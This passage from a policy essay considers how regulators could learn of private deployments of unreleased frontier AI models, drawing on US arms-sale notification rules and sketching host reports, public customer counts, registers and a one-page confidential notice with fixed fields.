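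Sellers can stay below the thresholds. In August 2020 the State Department's inspector general reported that the department had approved 4,221 below-threshold transfers involving Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since January 2017. They were worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total, an average of about $2.7 million each. A small sale is not evidence of evasion, but thousands of them can add up to an amount Congress would expect to hear about. If a $14 million threshold applied to each order, D could split C's $150 million contract into 11 orders of about $13.6 million and report none of them. An AI rule would therefore have to apply its threshold to the total that C and its affiliates bought over a year.

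The executive branch can also skip the waiting period. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency over Iran and let 22 transfers to three countries, worth about $8.1 billion, go ahead. Congress passed resolutions against some of them, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him. As of 2025, Congress had never blocked a proposed sale with such a resolution. The notices still gave members time to ask questions, win changes and argue in public.

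The comparison with AI is limited because the US government makes or licenses each of these arms sales, so it already knows about them and uses the notice to inform Congress. D normally needs no licence to supply a US bank, so if D failed to file a notice, the government might have no record of the deal.

### Second reports from hosts and customers

The cloud host and C could supply the missing file. A regulator that received a report from C but none from D would know to ask D. If D and its customers each forget to report one deal in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both would miss only one deal in 100. But their failures to report would not be independent if D and C had agreed to hide the contract, so a second report would help much more against carelessness than against fraud.

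Some customers already have to record their suppliers for regulators. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services, which supervisors can ask to see. C's Frankfurt office would probably have to list D. The register is meant to track how much the financial system depends on particular suppliers, so the entry might describe an AI service without mentioning that it used M. The register would be much more useful to an AI regulator if it also included the model version and whether that version was on general sale, provided that banking supervisors were allowed to share it.

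Customers might not know which model to name in a disclosure. A rule could require developers to tell every customer in writing which model and version they are using, and whether the model is not yet public.

Hosts can report the scale of a deployment more easily than the customer's identity. A rule could require them to report any block of, say, 1,000 or more chips that ran inference for someone other than the account holder. C's 2,000 chips would exceed that threshold, but the host might not know who was using them unless it resold M through its own service. D could also avoid the report by using its own data centre.

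Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest hosts, are not bound even by the accord's voluntary promises. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended the September meeting but did not sign, Hindustan Times reports. Hosts also have a commercial reason to disclose little, since companies that rent their machines may not want them to investigate those companies' customers. A legal duty on every large host would at least prevent hosts from winning business by disclosing less than their competitors.

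### What the public could see

Developers could publish totals, which would tell the public something about private deployments without identifying the customer. For example, a developer could state each quarter how many outside organisations had used a model that was not on general sale. A count of customers would work better than a share of computing, because a single customer's use could be too small to notice in that share.

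Small counts can identify customers, however. If D reported one such customer and a bank had just announced a large project with D, most readers would guess that the customer was the bank. D could instead report ranges: none, one to four, five to 20, and more than 20. Zero would have to be separate, because a monitor who read "fewer than five" couldn't tell whether D had any such customers.

The most useful statement to require would be that D had no such customers. It is short and would be either true or false. An employee who knew about C would see that it was false, and under the state laws a false statement about managing catastrophic risk can bring a penalty. Today D can avoid that penalty by making no statement.

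Anthropic's experiment with sharing usage data shows how easily public figures can omit business customers. *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, a blog post by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, describes a pilot in which three research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations. The sample covered consumer plans and left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. There is good reason for this, since businesses' contracts may forbid such use of their data. However, counting these customers would not require anyone to read their conversations.

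A public register would do the most to make private deployments visible, because everyone at C who used M could check whether D had listed it. It would also have the largest drawbacks. A water company might refuse help with its security if it had to appear on the list, and C's competitors would learn about its plans. A register could publish the customer's category at once and its name either a year later or when M went on general sale. By then most of the security reasons for hiding the name would probably have weakened. But if D never put M on general sale, the register would reveal C's name only if it used the one-year deadline.

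### A specimen notice

A confidential notice would give a regulator the most information with the least publicity, especially if an auditor checked it and D published the number of notices it had filed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own decisions. D could probably game a notice too, but the notice could be a single page with fixed fields, and it is easier to prove that a start date is false than that a discussion of risk is misleading.

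D's notice about C might look like this. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | M, version 3, with a fingerprint of the weights file; under a release hold; outside testers examined version 2 |
| Customer category | Bank, code 017; D will give its name within 24 hours of a request |
| Scale | Up to 2,000 chips and 6,000 users; API access from D's data centre |
| Safeguards | The filters used in outside tests, except that C may ask about fraud techniques; D keeps no prompts |
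| Start date | 11 January 2027, for ordinary banking work |
| Changes | Weekly retraining on C's records; D will report any change in safeguards within 72 hours |

The first and last fields would have shown that C has version 3 but outside testers saw version 2, which a customer list would not include. An official could then ask what had changed and whether anyone had tested the changes. The form leaves out the price because safety officials don't need it.

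A law would still have to specify which deployments need a notice. Price would be a poor threshold, because a small contract for M can matter more than a large one for an old model. Lawmakers could instead require a notice for any frontier model that was not on general sale, and none for a public model with its normal safeguards. It would make sense to also require one for a public model with weaker safeguards, such as the versions some GPT-5.6 partners reportedly had, because the public version's tests would not cover what the customer received.

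A rule without a minimum price would burden small customers. If a notice took ten hours of staff time at $200 an hour, it would cost $2,000, which is trivial next to C's $150 million a year but 4% of a $50,000 contract with a university laboratory. Regulators could reduce this burden by allowing one notice for a group of similar small customers on the same version with the same safeguards. The paperwork would be a small burden for a large developer even without grouping, since 250 separate notices would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one employee's working year.

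Delay would cost D more. If D had to wait 30 days after filing, as with most arms sales, it would lose about $12.3 million of C's payments during the six-month hold. More seriously, a cyber defender with an urgent flaw to fix could be attacked while it waited. Giving notice on the day access began would avoid both problems, but officials couldn't object before C had M. A compromise might be to require a waiting period only for installing M on a customer's own machines, since D could switch off API access later but might never recover a copied file.

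The notice would also need a rule for when D must report changes. If D reported every weekly retraining, officials would probably stop reading the updates, but a duty to report only "substantial" changes would let D decide which ones to report. D could send a monthly summary with the latest fingerprint, and report immediately if it removed a safeguard or if a standard test showed a large gain in a dangerous capability. Someone would have to define a large gain for each test.

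Lawmakers would also have to define "customer". If outside testers needed no notice, D could call C a tester, as it could under the state laws. If testers did need notice, D might have to file for every university that tested M for an afternoon. An exemption for unpaid access lasting less than, say, 30 days would cover most genuine testing but not a bank paying $150 million a year. The drug company that receives only reports written with M is harder to classify. It never uses the model, but if it didn't count as a customer, D could sell M's abilities without filing anything.

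Notices about government customers would need a separate channel. A regulator whose staff lacked security clearances couldn't read a notice about classified work, and the Department of War might not want a civilian agency to receive one. D could send the notice to a congressional committee with cleared staff, much as officials put sensitive details of an arms sale in a classified annex. Congress may be open to a limited version of this. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities might support mandatory reporting of AI incidents to Congress, though he expects a strong standalone AI bill to remain difficult to pass. A duty to report incidents would apply to C only after something had gone wrong, so Congress would have to extend it to cover deployments. The president could veto that extension, and an override would take 67 votes in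 the Senate and 290 in the House.
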